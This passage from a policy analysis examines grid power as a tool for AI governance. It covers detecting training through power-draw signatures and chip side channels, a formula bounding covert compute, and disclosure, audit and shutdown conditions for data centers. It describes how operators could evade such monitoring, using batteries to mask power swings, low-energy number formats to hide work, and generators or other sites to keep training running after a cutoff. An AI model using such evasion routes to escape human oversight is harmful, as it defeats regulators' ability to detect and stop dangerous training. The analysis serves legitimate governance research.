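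These results are promising, but they come from a simulated data center, and the researchers had to build their own model of inference. The method also detects training only indirectly, through a regular cycle. Some large batches of inference or the chips' power controls could produce a similar cycle.

Batteries could be a bigger problem because they can hide the swings in power use that indicate training. If a battery discharges while the chips calculate and recharges while they exchange results, the outside meter records a steady load and the operator loses no computing speed. Utilities may want data centers to install such batteries because rapid swings can disturb the grid, so a connection term that protects reliability could also remove the evidence of training. An inspector could put a second meter between the battery and the chips, but if the battery is inside the server racks, that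 meter would have to be much closer to the computers.

Measurements close to the chips can reveal more, but a utility has no such access to a customer's chips. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) reports an experiment in which a probe on a single Nvidia H200 chip took 10 million readings a second and recorded 930 samples of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. A classifier separated training, inference and non-AI computing with 97% accuracy, including on models it had not encountered. When the researchers disguised training as inference in four ways, an improved detector caught at least 99% of the training in three of them.

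Measuring how much hidden computing took place is harder than detecting a cycle. Different calculations use different amounts of energy, so the same electricity bill can correspond to very different amounts of work. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, derived a limit on how much work an operator could hide:

**hidden work ≤ (declared work × uncertainty in its energy cost + uncertainty in overhead energy) ÷ lowest energy cost of hidden work**

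Suppose a data center can do 100 units of work in a day and declares 50. Each declared unit could honestly use between 1 and 1.5 units of energy, so an inspector would have to accept an energy reading of up to 75, ignoring overhead. If the operator does the declared work with 50 units of energy, it can use the remaining 25 for hidden work. With a simpler number format that needs only 0.5 units of energy per unit of work, it can do another 50 units of work, doubling its computing without exceeding the accepted reading.

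On Nvidia A100 chips, the worst-case upper bound on hidden work was 116% of the machine's capacity in the declared number format. The bound can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster format. One schedule the researchers constructed could hide at least 41%. If an inspector could also repeat the declared work and observe how the chips were running, the bound fell to 5.9% under the strictest conditions. Power readings would therefore be much more useful as part of an inspection than on their own.

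Detecting training matters only if the rules forbid or limit training. American data center operators are allowed to train models without telling their utility. Even a perfect detector would not show whether a model had passed its safety tests.

### Why computing can continue without the grid

A utility can cut off a site's grid power, but the computers may keep running on backup generators or an on-site plant. If the site normally generates its own power, it might lose only its backup supply.

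Texas's emergency rules can protect the grid without stopping an AI system. When ERCOT is short of electricity, a data center that switches to its own generators has done what ERCOT needs. But switching to generators would also let a dangerous training run continue after a government ordered the data center's grid power cut. To stop the run, the government would also have to control the generators and perhaps their fuel.

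Operators can also continue a training run after a site loses power if they have copied the saved run to another site with enough chips. A finished model is usually easier to move because answering requests can take far fewer chips than the original training.

A company with several sites may need to move only part of its work. Suppose it trains a model at three equal data centers and has 30 days left when one loses power. If the other two can split the work perfectly, the remaining training takes 45 days instead. A 15-day delay might give officials time to investigate, but it would not stop the project. The delay could be longer, because not every training run divides easily between sites.

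### Three conditions compared

The conditions below range from a modest request for information to direct control over a site's operation.

| | Disclosure of owner and main tenant | Proof of an outside safety audit | Shutdown for reasons unrelated to the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | Good for owners, weaker for tenants | Needs a new law | Needs a new law with clear limits |
| Verification | Company records and leases | Certificate from a qualified auditor | Meter for grid power, inspection for computing |
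| Enforcement | Refuse or delay connection | Refuse connection or expansion | Disconnect the site |
| Ease of avoidance | Moderate | High if the company can train elsewhere | High if the site has generators or the company has other sites |

Disclosure of ownership has the strongest precedent, since AEP Ohio has asked about ownership and the Texas audit included questions about it. A utility can argue that it needs to know who will pay its bills and who could switch off a large load. It can make the same argument about a main tenant if the developer depends on that tenant's rent to pay for power.

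Utilities sometimes ask what computing is for, too. Hydro-Québec, Quebec's public utility, has a separate rate for customers that use at least 50 kW for blockchain computing, and it can require them to use less power at busy times. The rule is about electricity supply, but it is a precedent for classifying customers by what their computers do.

A disclosure rule would need precise definitions. It could require the names of anyone who controls the site and any tenant that reserves at least a quarter of its capacity, with an update whenever either changes. Regulators could check the answers against leases and company records, and a director could sign them, as in Ireland. Regulators could also refuse to connect a developer that did not answer. A tenant could still hide behind a subsidiary, and a cloud company could truthfully name itself as the tenant while a customer used the site to train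 a model. Disclosure would help officials find large AI sites, but it would not require anyone to develop AI more safely.

An audit condition would tie a data center's power connection to an AI safety audit. A utility could not judge the audit itself, but it could check whether a qualified body had issued a certificate. Utilities already do something similar when they wait for an electrical inspector's approval before connecting a building. If Congress adopted the twice-yearly audits in the House draft, a law could require utilities to accept those results. Without such audits, someone would first have to decide what counts as a safe model and who may certify it.

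Timing would also be a problem. A large project can wait years for a connection, so a model that passed an audit when the developer applied could be obsolete before the site opened. Twice-yearly audits over a 12-year contract like AEP Ohio's would mean 24 decisions about whether the site could keep its power. The utility would have to ask about models that did not exist when it signed the contract.

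Many sites also have more than one tenant. Suppose five companies use 20 MW each at a 100 MW data center and one fails its audit. Cutting off the whole site would penalize the other four. The utility could instead reduce the site's supply by 20 MW, but the landlord would decide which computers lost power. A lease requiring the landlord to remove the failing tenant would be more precise, and the utility's main role would then be to make the landlord enforce it.

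The company could avoid the condition by training the model at an off-grid site or in a state without the rule, then running the finished model at the original data center. To prevent this, the audit would have to cover the model wherever it is trained, rather than the data center. A direct duty on the AI company would do that more simply.

A shutdown order would be easier to carry out than to justify. Texas already requires rapid cut-offs and PJM has proposed them, but only to protect the grid, and these terms don't give anyone a general power to stop AI development.

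AI Now Institute's *Infrastructure Risk* recommends that cities keep the right to cut a data center's power in an emergency such as a heat wave. That right is meant to protect residents' electricity, so it would not help officials who feared what an AI model might do on a day with plenty of power. Those officials would need a law specifying who could order a shutoff, on what evidence and for how long. The law would also have to require the operator to turn off its generators and bar it from moving the work elsewhere.

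A mistaken shutdown would cost a 1 GW site about $30 million to $66 million a day, based on the revenue estimates used earlier. A hospital or bank might also depend on computers in the same building. Officials could ask operators to identify such services in advance and give them separate circuits, which would make a narrower shutdown possible.

### The case for using power

Supporters can point out that few organizations build the largest sites. E&E News' *AI power demand creates 'high likelihood, high impact' grid risks* names Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic among the developers of gigawatt-scale complexes. It also cites an EPRI estimate that AI could need up to 50 GW of peak power by 2030. If all of that went to 1 GW sites, inspectors would have only 50 to visit. These sites need land, power lines and years of planning, so they are hard to build in secret.

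Delays cost developers so much money that a government offering a faster connection could ask for substantial commitments in return. The customer then stays under contract for a decade or more, which gives the utility regular contact with the site, whereas a single building permit would give officials less reason to return.

The weakness in this argument is that officials have the most leverage before a site connects, when they know least about the models it will run. Once the data center is open, they may have to choose between a small fine and an expensive disconnection. A law could add options in between, such as refusing extra capacity to a company that broke its commitments. That would work best on a company that was still growing and had no quick way to generate its own power.

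Counting large sites also misses smaller ones. A model may need a gigawatt-scale site for training but only a few megawatts for harmful use. Power conditions could therefore give officials some warning of the largest projects, but they would be a poor way to control every copy of a finished model.

### The case against

A utility has no particular ability to judge whether an AI model could deceive its operators or help someone build a weapon, so if it had to decide, it might approve unsafe projects or delay harmless ones. Supporters of power conditions can answer that an AI agency should make the decision and the utility should only check the result. This solves much of the expertise problem, but an agency with that authority could also fine the AI company or block its model directly. Withholding power would then be useful mainly if the company ignored the agency's orders.

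Officials could also misuse the same authority for political ends. Governor Abbott paused Texas grid approvals during an election campaign, and critics accused him of political theater. A government with broader power over AI could delay the connection of a company whose models or executives it disliked. Even if it never cut anyone off, companies might change their models' answers about politics to avoid the risk.

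A statute could limit this danger by requiring published evidence, equal treatment and a court's approval before any shutdown. In a real emergency, it could allow a brief shutdown first, with a court hearing within days. These limits would make abuse easier to challenge, but a company might still give in to an abusive demand because a few days without power would cost it more than complying.

Strict conditions could also push developers toward jurisdictions with weaker rules. A state that required model audits might lose new data centers to a neighbor without improving the models. A federal law would prevent this competition between states, but companies could still move training abroad. Sanders's bill is meant to address this by banning exports of computing hardware for AI data centers to countries without comparable laws. That would make relocation harder while those countries depended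 on American chips.
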